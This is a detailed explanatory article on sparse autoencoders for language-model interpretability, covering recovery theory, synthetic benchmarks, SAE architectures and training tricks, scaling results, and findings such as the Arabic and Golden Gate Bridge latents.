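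The proof requires perfect recovery of every possible code, so, as O'Neill and colleagues point out, it doesn't contradict earlier theorems in which a ReLU encoder that starts close to the true directions finds the active features for most randomly drawn codes. Garg and colleagues' bound also holds for on-or-off features read with a bias and an activation function, so a ReLU doesn't remove the k² in the worst case either.

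To measure this gap, O'Neill and colleagues made artificial data with 16 features in eight dimensions, with three features active at a time. They measured how well the inferred feature values correlated with the true ones. When they supplied the true directions, an encoder with an extra hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE's, and optimizing each code separately did best. When the methods also had to learn the directions, sparse coding beat the SAE by more than 10% on the values and by about 10% on the directions. A poor encoder can therefore also worsen the dictionary, because training adjusts the directions to fit the codes the encoder produces.

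### Finding the directions from the data

In practice both the codes and the directions are unknown, so we need to know whether the data could have come from a different set of features. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved a theorem that comes close to step 4. It assumes that no two different codes with at most k active features produce the same activation. Suppose a learned dictionary has as many latents as there are features and reproduces every activation exactly from at most k latents. Given enough suitable samples, it must be the original dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its entries, regardless of which algorithm found it.

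The reason is easiest to see when k, the number of features active at once, is small. If only one feature is active at a time, every activation lies on a line along some feature's direction, and a dictionary limited to one latent at a time needs a latent on each of those lines. If two features can be active, the activations with features 1 and 2 fill a plane, and those with features 1 and 3 fill another plane that meets the first only along feature 1's line. Since two latents must span each plane, one of them has to lie on that line.

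This also explains why features that always occur together can't be separated. Suppose all the French text in a data set is legal and all the legal text is French. The data contain the plane spanned by the two features' directions, but no second plane that crosses it along either direction, so many other pairs of latents would fit equally well. If the two features also keep a fixed ratio of strengths, a single latent for their sum can replace the pair, so fewer latents are active.

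Hillar and Sommer guarantee uniqueness if there are k + 1 random samples for each possible set of k features. With 16 features, three of them active, that is 4 × 560 = 2,240 samples. With a million features, 100 of them active, the number of samples has more than 440 digits. These counts are sufficient but not necessary, and Hillar and Sommer expected others to be able to reduce them. But no real data set comes close to covering every combination, so a guarantee for language models would need further assumptions about how features combine.

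The other conditions are also hard to meet. Trained dictionaries leave some reconstruction error, and nobody knows how many latents would match the number of features. Codes are also not unique for the pairs of opposite features in the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, because the two features cancel when they are equally strong. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists near-opposite directions among the characteristics that make the classical theory hard to apply to SAEs.

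### Perfect reconstruction with the wrong latents

The theorem depends on a strict limit on the number of active latents. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini et al., 2025) showed that without this limit, an SAE with more latents than features can reach zero reconstruction error without recovering any of the features.

A dictionary can reconstruct activations perfectly even when its latents don't match the features. Suppose two features lie along (1, 0) and (0, 1), and three latents have the directions (0.71, 0.71), (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Each latent's value is its dot product with the activation, followed by a ReLU. If the first feature is active at strength 1, the latents' values are 0.71, 0.71 and 0, and the weighted sum of their directions is (1, 0). The second feature is reconstructed the same way from the first and third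 latents. Yet every latent points at least 45 degrees away from either feature, and the first one fires for both. The correct dictionary has the same reconstruction error, so the pressure to find the features has to come from the sparsity constraint. When only one feature is active, for example, a limit of one active latent would rule out the wrong dictionary, which uses two.

Tang and colleagues also showed that training can get stuck at worse solutions. In their simplest case, one latent fires for both of two features and reconstructs each as an equal mix of the two, while a second latent never fires. Changing only the encoder or only the decoder doesn't improve the solution, and the idle latent gets no signal that would make it fire. They proved that such points are common, with one for every way an encoder can divide the features into groups, as long as some group has more than one member.

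Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analyzed a simpler SAE, with the same weights in the encoder and decoder, no biases and no sparsity penalty. If the features form opposite pairs or polygons, using the true directions minimizes its reconstruction error, but the latents' values can still be wrong. With the triangle and feature strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, those values are 0.3, 0 and 0. Part of this error comes from information the layer had already lost, since strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce exactly the same activation.

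Cui and colleagues prove full recovery only as features become so rare that almost no input has more than one. They also require that no two directions have a positive dot product. At most 2m directions in m dimensions can meet that condition, so the guarantee covers at most two features per dimension, far fewer than in most accounts of superposition. As Shi and colleagues stress, these theorems don't show that SAEs trained on language models must fail, since each one concerns a simplified model. Experiments are still needed to find out how often training produces the right latents.

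### Tests where the answer is known

Tang and colleagues tested their theory on a benchmark in which 1,000 features share 768 dimensions and about ten are active at a time. They trained SAEs with 16,000 latents and counted a feature as recovered if some latent's encoder weights had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with its direction. Three designs that keep only a set number of the largest latent values recovered 84 to 85% of the features. Two designs that use a ReLU or a learned threshold recovered none. The plain ReLU design's average best cosine similarity was 0.205, only slightly above the roughly 0.15 expected from 16,000 random directions. In the successful designs, fixing some latents to true directions in advance raised recovery of the remaining features by three to five percentage points, which supports the view that the data alone did not constrain the solution enough.

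Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) set a harder test in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, which also compares SAEs on language models with partly random ones. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each activation a weighted sum of about 20 of them. Every SAE got 3,200 latents and a target L0 (the average number of active latents) of 20, so both settings matched the true values. They measured reconstruction by explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces, and recovery by the cosine similarity between each true direction and the nearest latent.

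In the easier of the two regimes, every feature was active on 0.6% of inputs. TopK, a design that keeps the 20 largest latent values on each input, recovered 99.9% of the features. Three other designs, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, reached an explained variance of about 0.67 but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, which applies the limit to the average over a batch, had a latent with a similarity above 0.8 for only three of the 3,200 features.

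A dictionary with the wrong directions can still reach an explained variance of 0.67. Any 20 perpendicular directions in a space of 100 dimensions capture a fifth of the variance of random data on average, and an SAE captures much more because it can choose a different 20 out of 3,200 for each input. TopK's success shows that the data contained enough information to find the features, so the other three designs failed because of how they were built and trained. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's hard limit leaves less room for alternative solutions, which fits the role of sparsity in the three-latent example.

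In the second regime, the features' frequencies ranged from about three in a million inputs to six in a hundred, closer to the long tails that researchers find in language models. All four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. Missing the rest adds little to the error that training reduces, because at similar strengths the most common feature contributes about 20,000 times as much to the total error as the rarest.

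These numbers probably overstate the difficulty an SAE faces in a language model. With 20 active features out of 3,200, k ln(d/k) is about 101 and the layer has only 100 dimensions, so even an optimizer given the true directions would have no margin. In the same paper, the SAEs for the language model Gemma 2 2B had 73,728 latents for a layer of 2,304 dimensions, with an L0 of 160 in one typical setting. If those figures were close to the true d and k, the formula would give about 980, well below the layer's width.

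In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) made a test with more room but more complicated data. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with 34 active on average. They estimate that the closest directions overlap about as much as they would in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B that stored a billion features. About two thirds of the features belong to trees like "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever". A feature in a tree can be active only if its parent is active and its siblings are not. Other features tend to occur together. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents because the paper assumes that dictionaries for language models also have fewer latents than there are features.

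| Test | Features d | Dimensions m | Active at once k | Latents n | k ln(d/k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | 1,000 | 768 | about 10 | 16,000 | 46 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 100 | about 20 | 3,200 | 101 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 16,384 | 768 | about 34 | 4,096 | 210 |

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso scored each latent on how well its activity matched that of its closest feature. This F1 score combines the share of the latent's activations that are correct with the share of the feature's occurrences that it catches, with 1 being perfect. The best design, Matryoshka, reached about 0.88. At higher L0, latents caught more occurrences but also gave more false alarms, so no setting came close to 1. They also trained linear probes on the correct labels for the 4,096 most frequent features, and these probes averaged 0.974.

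A probe of this kind takes a weighted sum and compares it with a threshold, much as a single latent in an SAE's encoder does. An encoder with the right weights could therefore detect these features almost perfectly in one pass. In this test, at least, the amortization gap seems to matter little, and the SAEs fall short mainly because they must find the features without labels.

Matching pursuit, a more powerful encoder, recovered the features poorly even though it had the highest explained variance of the five designs. It chooses latents one at a time, each time subtracting what the chosen latent explains and looking for the best match to the remainder. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the same features into fewer dimensions, its explained variance went up while its match with the true features went down. They concluded that it was using accidental overlaps between directions to improve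 the reconstruction. O'Neill and colleagues may have had better results with sparse coding because of the size of the dictionary, since with only one latent for every four features, the latents also have to account for features that have no latent of their own.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard their benchmark as a best case because every feature in it really is a direction. They argue that if SAEs fail even there, their failures on language models can't be explained only by the linear representation hypothesis being false. That is a fair objection to the most common excuse for those failures. But they also handicapped the SAEs with a small dictionary, and Hillar and Sommer's theorem doesn't apply to a dictionary with fewer latents than features.

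Synthetic data also leave out a good deal about real models. Some concepts in language models may need several dimensions instead of one direction. All three tests scatter their directions more or less evenly, whereas a real model may place related features close together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say that their trees and correlations are simplifications, and that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to simulate. They also had to guess the number of features, how many are active at once and how much they overlap, since nobody knows these numbers for a language model. Such choices can change which design looks best. Matryoshka came first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's test, did about as well as TopK in the one by Tang and colleagues, and recovered less than a quarter as many features as TopK in the long-tailed data of Korznikov and colleagues.

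## How a sparse autoencoder works

The designs that ranked so differently on synthetic data are variations on one algorithm. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) described the version that later papers use as their baseline, and applied it to a one-layer transformer whose MLP had 512 neurons.

*Towards Monosemanticity* collected 10 billion MLP activations by running a transformer on 40 million passages of text and keeping the activations for 250 tokens from each passage. It shuffled them so that every training batch mixed many sources, and used about 8 billion of them for training, each only once. Its dictionaries ranged from 512 to 131,072 latents.

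Bricken and colleagues also tried classical sparse coding methods, but preferred the SAE for two reasons. It scales to billions of examples, and its encoder has much the same form as an MLP layer, so it is less likely than a stronger method to find features that the transformer itself can't use.

### One pass, with numbers

For an activation x, the encoder computes the latents' values z and the decoder computes the reconstruction x̂:

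z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Each latent has a row of weights in W_enc, a bias in b_enc and a direction, which is its column in W_dec. The vector b is a central point of the activations, so the latents only have to describe how x differs from it. Training adjusts all of these to minimize the average of

L = |x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + ⋯ + z_n)

The first term is the squared error. The second is the sparsity penalty, known as an L1 penalty, and λ sets its weight.

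Suppose a sparse autoencoder has four latents and receives the activation x = (3, 2). With b = (1, 1), x − b = (2, 1). To keep the arithmetic short, let each latent's encoder weights equal its direction and every encoder bias equal −0.5.

| Latent | Direction | Dot product with x − b | After the bias | Value z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 |
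| 4 | (−0.6, −0.8) | −2 | −2.5 | 0 |

The decoder adds 1.5 × (1, 0) and 0.5 × (0, 1) to b, which gives x̂ = (2.5, 1.5). Both coordinates are off by 0.5, so the squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × (1.5 + 0.5) = 0.2 and the loss is 0.7. Raising the first two biases to −0.05 would cut the loss on this input to 0.295. But the same biases apply to every input, and higher ones might make the latents fire on the wrong inputs, so training has to find a compromise.

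Halving all the latents' values and doubling the lengths of their directions would halve the penalty without changing x̂ or making anything sparser. To prevent this, Bricken and colleagues kept every direction at length one. *Scaling Monosemanticity* instead multiplies each latent's value in the penalty by the length of its direction.

In a trained SAE, a latent's encoder weights usually differ from its direction. Bricken and colleagues found that latents with similar directions had encoder weights that pointed further apart, which helps stop one latent from firing for another's inputs. Neel Nanda, who replicated the work on a different one-layer model, found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder weights and its direction.

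### Measuring the result

Three measures appear in nearly every paper on SAEs. The first is L0, the average number of active latents per token. In the example above, two latents are active.

Explained variance compares the reconstruction with the crudest possible guess, which is to output the mean activation x̄ every time:

explained variance = 1 − (average of |x − x̂|²) / (average of |x − x̄|²)

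The fraction of variance explained is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for an SAE that does no better than predicting the mean activation. Some papers report the fraction of variance unexplained, which is 1 minus this value.

Loss recovered measures the effect on the language model's predictions. Researchers run the model with x̂ in place of x and record its loss on the next token, L_SAE. They compare this with the model's normal loss, L_normal, and with its loss when they ablate the activation, which usually means setting it to zero:

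loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_SAE) / (L_ablated − L_normal)

The percentage of loss recovered depends heavily on the ablation. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 normally and 3.2 with the SAE. If ablation raises it to 13.0, the SAE recovers 9.8/10 = 98% of the loss. If a milder ablation raises it only to 4.0, the same SAE recovers 0.8/1 = 80%.

Setting the residual stream to zero is about as harsh as an ablation can be, because it deletes everything that the earlier layers computed for a token. Comparing an SAE with this ablation therefore makes the SAE look better than it is. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) report that their largest SAE for OpenAI's GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss by this measure, but GPT-4 with the SAE in place predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Bricken and colleagues, who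 removed the MLP for their comparison, also considered their percentages too high. In informal experiments, they reached similar percentages by training a transformer with a small MLP from scratch. The increase in loss, 0.2 in the example, avoids this problem, and recent collections of SAEs report it instead.

### Activations that come out too small

The L1 penalty makes the latents' values too low even when exact reconstruction is possible. In the worked example, values of 2 and 1 would reconstruct x exactly, for a loss of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. Values of 1.95 and 0.95 reconstruct x less accurately but lower the loss to 0.295. In general, if a latent's direction is at right angles to those of the other active latents and exact reconstruction requires the value a, setting the latent to z adds (a − z)² + λz to the loss. This is smallest at z = a − λ/2, so with λ = 1, a latent that should be 1 is set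 to 1/2.

Gao and colleagues tested directly for this effect, called shrinkage. They kept the same latents active on each input and adjusted only their values to reduce the error. The values rose on average in SAEs with an L1 penalty, but not in TopK SAEs, which have no such penalty. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeats the test on an L1 SAE, where the adjustment raised the values by nearly a quarter and closed 91% of the SAE's reconstruction gap. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the adjustment closed only part of the gap between the L1 and TopK designs, so shrinkage was not the L1 design's only weakness there.

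Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, traced shrinkage to the encoder's double role. It decides which latents are active, where a penalty is useful, and it also estimates how strong they are, where a penalty only does harm. Their Gated SAE separates the two. If s is the dot product of a latent's encoder weights with x − b, then

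z = ReLU(rs + b_mag) if s + b_gate > 0, and z = 0 otherwise

where each latent learns its own scale r and its own two biases. The penalty applies only to the positive part of s + b_gate. Because an on/off switch gives training no gradient to follow, the loss also includes a second reconstruction error, computed from those positive parts with a frozen copy of the decoder. In models of up to seven billion parameters, Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents for similar accuracy. Each training step costs up to 50% more, so the comparison allowed the ordinary SAEs 50% more latents.

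With shared encoder weights, a Gated encoder is equivalent to a simpler one with a threshold θ for each latent:

JumpReLU(s) = s if s > θ, and 0 otherwise

In the worked example, biases of 0 and thresholds of 0.5 would give values of 2, 1, 0 and 0 and reconstruct the input exactly. The ReLU with a bias of −0.5 sets the same weak signals to 0, but it also subtracts 0.5 from the strong ones.

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained this design with a penalty of λ for each active latent, regardless of its value. The threshold θ is hard to learn because, on nearly every input, a tiny change in it switches nothing on or off, so the loss stays the same and the gradient is zero. The average loss over many inputs does change, because a slightly higher threshold switches off a few activations, each of which lowers the penalty by λ but adds some error. Rajamanoharan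 and colleagues estimated this trade-off from the signals that fall in a narrow window around θ. The threshold settles where the two effects balance. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately than Gated ones at the same L0, and at least as accurately as TopK.

### Setting the sparsity directly

A given λ doesn't correspond to any particular L0, so a researcher who wants about 50 active latents has to train several SAEs with different λs and keep the one whose L0 is closest to 50. Comparisons between designs are also less reliable when their L0s don't match.

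Gao and colleagues avoided λ by adopting a 2013 rule that keeps the K largest latent values on each input and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then just the squared error. The researcher chooses K, unlike k, the number of features actually active. At the same L0, TopK reconstructed activations better than the ReLU design, and its advantage grew with dictionary size.

But TopK uses K latents for every token, however simple or complicated. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the limit to a whole batch instead, keeping the B × K largest values in a batch of B tokens, wherever they occur. With K = 1, TopK would drop the second latent in the worked example, but BatchTopK would keep it if the batch contained only one other token and that token's largest value was below 1.

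If the BatchTopK rule stayed in place after training, a latent's value would depend on which other tokens shared the batch. Bussmann and colleagues replace the rule with a fixed threshold, which is the smallest value kept in each batch, averaged over many batches. This makes the finished SAE a JumpReLU SAE with one threshold for all latents. In a test on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, some tokens used a single latent and others more than 80. The lowest counts came from the marker that opens a text, where the activation contains little information. BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than TopK on both models tested. It also had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU, but on Gemma 2 2B, the larger model, JumpReLU disturbed the model's predictions less except at the lowest L0.

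JumpReLU's main inconvenience has since gone. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2 Technical Paper*, replaced its penalty with one that pulls the number of active latents toward a chosen target T:

λ(2/T)(number of active latents − T)²

A second penalty targets latents that fire too often, which are a known side effect of both TopK and JumpReLU. An aggressive version eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens.

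### Latents that never fire

If a latent's signal is negative on every input, its value is always zero, and so is the gradient that could change it. These latents are called dead, and large dictionaries have many of them. *Scaling Monosemanticity* counts a latent as dead if it stays at zero for ten million tokens. By that measure, about 2% of latents were dead in a dictionary of one million, 35% in one of four million and 65% in one of 34 million. Gao and colleagues found up to 90% dead when they took no steps to prevent it.

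Bricken and colleagues revived dead latents by resampling them. At four points in training, they identified the latents that had not fired for 12,500 steps. For each one, they drew an input at random, favouring those that the SAE reconstructed badly, and used that input, rescaled to length one, as the latent's new direction. They pointed its encoder weights the same way but made them a fifth of the usual length, so that at first the latent would fire only weakly and on similar inputs. Resampling produced more interpretable latents and a lower loss, though each round caused a spike in the loss.

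Gao and colleagues used an auxiliary loss instead. If e = x − x̂ is the part of the activation that the SAE missed, the 512 dead latents with the strongest signals produce an estimate ê of it, and the training loss becomes

|x − x̂|² + α|e − ê|²

with α typically 1/32. The dead latents now get a gradient, and it pushes them toward whatever the live ones leave unexplained. Gao and colleagues also started each latent with encoder weights that matched its direction. Together, these measures left only 7% of the latents dead in a dictionary of 16 million.

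A sparse autoencoder with few dead latents can still waste capacity. Bricken and colleagues found a cluster of latents that each fired on roughly one token in 10 million, and they could interpret almost none of them. In Nanda's replication, no latents were dead, but more than half fired on fewer than one token in 10,000, and nearly all of these had almost the same encoder weights.

### General latents that give way to specific ones

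Suppose a dictionary has one latent for dogs and another for golden retrievers. A text about a golden retriever should activate both. But if the golden-retriever latent's direction already includes the dog direction, that latent can reconstruct the activation without the dog latent. Training favours using fewer active latents, so it favours a dog latent that fires for every dog except golden retrievers. Researchers call this absorption. Larger dictionaries have more specific latents that can absorb general ones in this way.

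The Matryoshka design of 2025, named after Russian nesting dolls, counters this by training several dictionaries inside one another. The researcher chooses increasing sizes, say 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 latents. The first 2,000 must reconstruct the activation on their own, then the first 8,000, and then all 32,000. With x̂₁, x̂₂ and x̂₃ for these reconstructions, the loss is

|x − x̂₁|² + |x − x̂₂|² + |x − x̂₃|²

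together with a sparsity rule from one of the other designs. If the dog latent is among the first 2,000 and the golden-retriever latent is not, the smallest dictionary can't rely on the specific latent. The dog latent then has to fire for golden retrievers too. Nothing in the loss assigns general concepts to the first group, but they are more frequent, so a small dictionary reduces its error most by covering them.

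Google DeepMind trained its newest collection with the Matryoshka method, and its *Gemma Scope* page credits the method with finding more useful concepts. McDougall and colleagues listed as an open question whether Matryoshka SAEs help with a related problem, in which a general latent splits into several narrower ones as the dictionary grows.

### What more latents and more compute bought

Gao and colleagues made the most thorough early study of how SAEs improve with size. They trained TopK SAEs on activations from five sixths of the way through GPT-4, up to 16 million latents and 40 billion tokens. With the best allocation of a given amount of compute, the error fell along a power law. For SAEs that they trained until the error stopped improving, they fitted a formula to the squared error, as a share of the error from always guessing the mean:

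error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln K − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln K ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln K)

Only the first part depends on n, the number of latents. For K = 32, the formula gives an error of about 0.42 with 131,072 latents and 0.30 with 16.8 million, so making the dictionary 128 times as large raises explained variance from 58% to 70%. The second part is about 0.20, so the fit predicts that no number of latents would push explained variance above 80% at this sparsity. Gao and colleagues had not expected this limit. They suggested that activations contain other kinds of structure or, in the extreme case, unstructured noise. If so, step 1 of the argument would describe only part of an activation.

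Larger dictionaries also need more training data. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents in the dictionary. The compute per token also grows in proportion to n, so doubling the dictionary roughly triples the total compute. Autoencoders trained on larger language models needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionary grew.

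*Scaling Monosemanticity*, from the same spring, describes a similar power law for SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet with an L1 penalty. Its three dictionaries explained at least 65% of the variance with fewer than 300 latents active per token. As the compute budget grew, the best number of latents rose somewhat faster than the best number of training steps.

Gao and colleagues warned against treating lower reconstruction error as the goal. An SAE with unlimited latents and K = 1 could give every possible activation its own latent, which would reconstruct the activations perfectly without explaining them. They therefore ran other tests, including whether single latents could do 61 classification tasks, and larger dictionaries generally did better on these too. But a large share of the activations they sampled, especially in GPT-4, did not fit a single clear meaning.

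### Dictionaries anyone can use

Few researchers can afford to train dictionaries on this scale, and much of the field therefore relies on published ones. In July 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of hundreds of SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Llama Scope is a similar collection for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

Google DeepMind (2025) followed with Gemma Scope 2 in December. It covers all five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, with JumpReLU SAEs for the attention output, MLP output and residual stream of every layer. The dictionaries have 16,000 or 256,000 latents, or up to a million at four layers of each model, and their target L0s range from 10 to 150. Every SAE also has a version fine-tuned for the chat model on that model's own replies to users. The release includes transcoders, which reproduce what a layer computes instead of rebuilding one activation.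 McDougall and colleagues write in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that they had by then given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority and were more interested in applying the tools than in designing new ones.

Two collections for Alibaba's Qwen3 models followed in 2026, Qwen-Scope and one by He, Wang and colleagues. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents the second, which covers the instruction-tuned models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters and also uses JumpReLU. He, Wang and colleagues promised to release the weights within months. The other widely used design is BatchTopK. Korznikov and colleagues chose JumpReLU and BatchTopK as their main test cases because both were popular and did best on SAEBench, a standard set of tests. The plain ReLU design with an L1 penalty is now used mostly as a baseline.

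He and colleagues found that raising L0 from 80 to 160 hardly changed explained variance but generally brought the model's predictions closer to normal, so neither measure can substitute for the other. Their SAE reconstructions disturbed the model's predictions most when they replaced attention outputs, whereas those in Gemma Scope 2 did so when they replaced the residual stream. The two teams used different models and training data, and it isn't clear which of these differences changed the ranking.

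## What sparse dictionaries have found in trained models

Researchers have no list of a language model's true features to check latents against, so they test whether one description covers the inputs that activate a latent, and whether changing the latent's value alters the model's output as the description predicts. The second test adds evidence because an SAE is trained without information about what the rest of the model does with the activations.

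### One latent in detail

Bricken and colleagues studied a dictionary of 4,096 latents for their one-layer, 512-neuron transformer. The latent they examined in most detail fires on Arabic script. A program can recognise the script from the characters alone, so they could score millions of tokens automatically.

The latent is highly specific to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens that activate the latent. Arabic's share rises from 25% among the weakest activations to 98% among those above 5.

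This Arabic latent is less sensitive, so it misses some Arabic text. Across about 40 million tokens, its activation correlated at 0.74 with the automatic score. It does not fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic "the", where a different Arabic latent fires instead.

Bricken and colleagues multiplied the latent's direction by the weights between the MLP and the output to find out which next tokens the latent promotes. This works well in a one-layer model, where those last steps are nearly linear. Arabic characters formed a separate group among the tokens it promoted most. The researchers then ablated the latent on real text, which made the transformer worse at predicting Arabic characters. When they gave the transformer the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the latent at its highest observed value, the transformer produced Arabic script instead of continuing to count.

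No single neuron matches the Arabic latent. The neuron with the closest activity responds to a mixture of non-English languages, and 27 neurons contribute noticeably to the latent's direction. Bricken and colleagues also trained a second transformer on the same data from different random starting weights. Its dictionary also had an Arabic latent, whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first. Across the dictionary, the median correlation between a latent and its best match in the second transformer was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. So most latents are not accidents of one training run, although the same method applied to the same kind of text could produce the same artefacts twice.

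Latents for Hebrew, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing computer data as letters and digits) passed similar tests. Bricken and colleagues picked all four because they were easy to check, so these cases show that such latents exist, but not that they are typical.

### Ratings of typical latents

Adam Jermyn, a member of the team, rated a random sample of latents and neurons without being told which was which. He looked at the inputs that activated each one and the tokens it promoted, formed a hypothesis, and gave a score out of 14 based on his confidence in the hypothesis, its specificity, and how well the inputs and tokens fitted it. The median neuron scored 0 because he could not form a hypothesis about it. The median latent scored 12, and the team considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

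The sample covered 162 latents and neurons. Jermyn rated weak and strong activations separately, because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic if one examines only the inputs that activate them most. Latents were less consistent at low activations, which could mean that their directions are slightly off. The difference between latents and neurons is far too large to be chance, but it rests on the judgment of one person who had worked on the project.

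Bricken and colleagues then automated the test. Anthropic's model Claude wrote a description of each latent from examples, then in a new conversation used only that description to predict the latent's activation on unseen text. Its predictions were much better for latents than for neurons, although latents from a transformer with shuffled weights had an even higher median score. Claude was also asked to identify the tokens that a latent promotes from a list in which half were random. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons. The second result is harder to dismiss because the promoted tokens depend on weights that were not used to train the SAE.

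The dictionary recovered 79% of the loss. Bricken and colleagues stayed neutral on whether models are "in some fundamental sense composed of features" or features are only a convenient description.

### Comparison with other directions

A dictionary should also do better than other ways of choosing directions. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, tested this on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a small open language model. They compared SAE latents with the residual stream's own axes, random directions, principal components, and directions from independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the data's distribution is least like a bell curve.

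GPT-4 described each direction from five strongly activating passages. GPT-3.5 then used the description to predict the activations on ten other passages, five strongly activating and five random. Each direction's score was the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. With 150 directions per method, latents scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers. By layer 4 they were about level with ICA, and in the final layer they had almost no advantage. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that latents in late layers may be easier to describe by their effect on the output, which GPT-4 was not shown.

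Even in an early layer, the scores varied widely. The first five latents in the layer 1 dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. GPT-4 described the third as responding to the letter W and words that begin with it. Its description of the second, "actions performed by a subject or object", did not help predict that latent's activations.

Dictionaries with fewer latents than the layer has dimensions scored about as well as larger ones, so a readable dictionary is no evidence that a layer has more features than dimensions (step 2 of the argument). Cunningham and colleagues also found that reconstruction error rose smoothly as they made the latents sparser. No level of sparsity stood out as the natural one, which they took as some evidence against a single correct sparse decomposition.

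Their other main experiment asked how many latents it takes to change a particular behaviour. A model that reads "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to" should continue with "Bob". If "Vanessa" replaces "Bob" in the first sentence, it should continue with "Vanessa". Cunningham and colleagues ran Pythia-410M on both versions and recorded the latents' values at one layer. They then ran the first version again, but changed its activation x to

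x′ = x + (z̄₁ − z₁)v₁ + (z̄₂ − z₂)v₂ + ⋯

with one term for each latent they had chosen to edit. Here v is the latent's direction, z its value in the "Bob" version and z̄ its value in the "Vanessa" version. The edit changes only the chosen latents and leaves in place whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.

They added latents to the edit one by one, starting with those that brought the model's predictions closest to its predictions for "Vanessa". On average over 50 examples, producing the same shift in predictions took fewer latents than principal components, and changed the activation less in total. A dictionary trained without a sparsity penalty had no such advantage. This is evidence, from one simple task, that sparse latents isolate the information behind this behaviour better than principal components do.

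The sparser dictionaries also captured less of the activation, so they accounted for less of the model's behaviour. Replacing the whole activation in layer 2 of Pythia-70M with its reconstruction raised perplexity from 25 to 40, making the model as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens instead of 25.

### Abstract concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet

These were very small models, and it was unclear whether SAEs would work on one that people actually used. *Scaling Monosemanticity* applied them to the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet.

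The best-known latent fires on the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are almost all references to the bridge, while weaker ones include other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. Claude 3 Opus graded about 1,000 of its activations from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match) and judged the strong ones highly consistent with the description. When the Anthropic team gave Sonnet the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek, this latent had the highest average activation every time. It also fired on photographs of the bridge, although the SAE had trained only on text. Since a photograph and a Greek sentence share no surface features, the shared response must come from Sonnet's own processing.

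Another latent responds to errors in computer code. It fired on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions. The team then clamped the latent, which means they fixed its value regardless of the input. Clamping it to a high value made Sonnet produce a false error message for correct code. When they clamped it to a large negative value and gave Sonnet code with a bug, Sonnet gave the output that the corrected code would have produced.

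A third latent fires on functions that add numbers, including those that do so only by calling another function. The team clamped it to five times its maximum while Sonnet worked out the result of a function that multiplies 1 by 2. Sonnet answered 3 and said that the function returns the sum.

Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its maximum activation made Sonnet describe itself as the bridge. Such experiments show that a latent's direction can influence the output in a way that fits the latent's description. But the clamped values are far above any that occur naturally, so the experiments are weak evidence about what the latent does in ordinary use.

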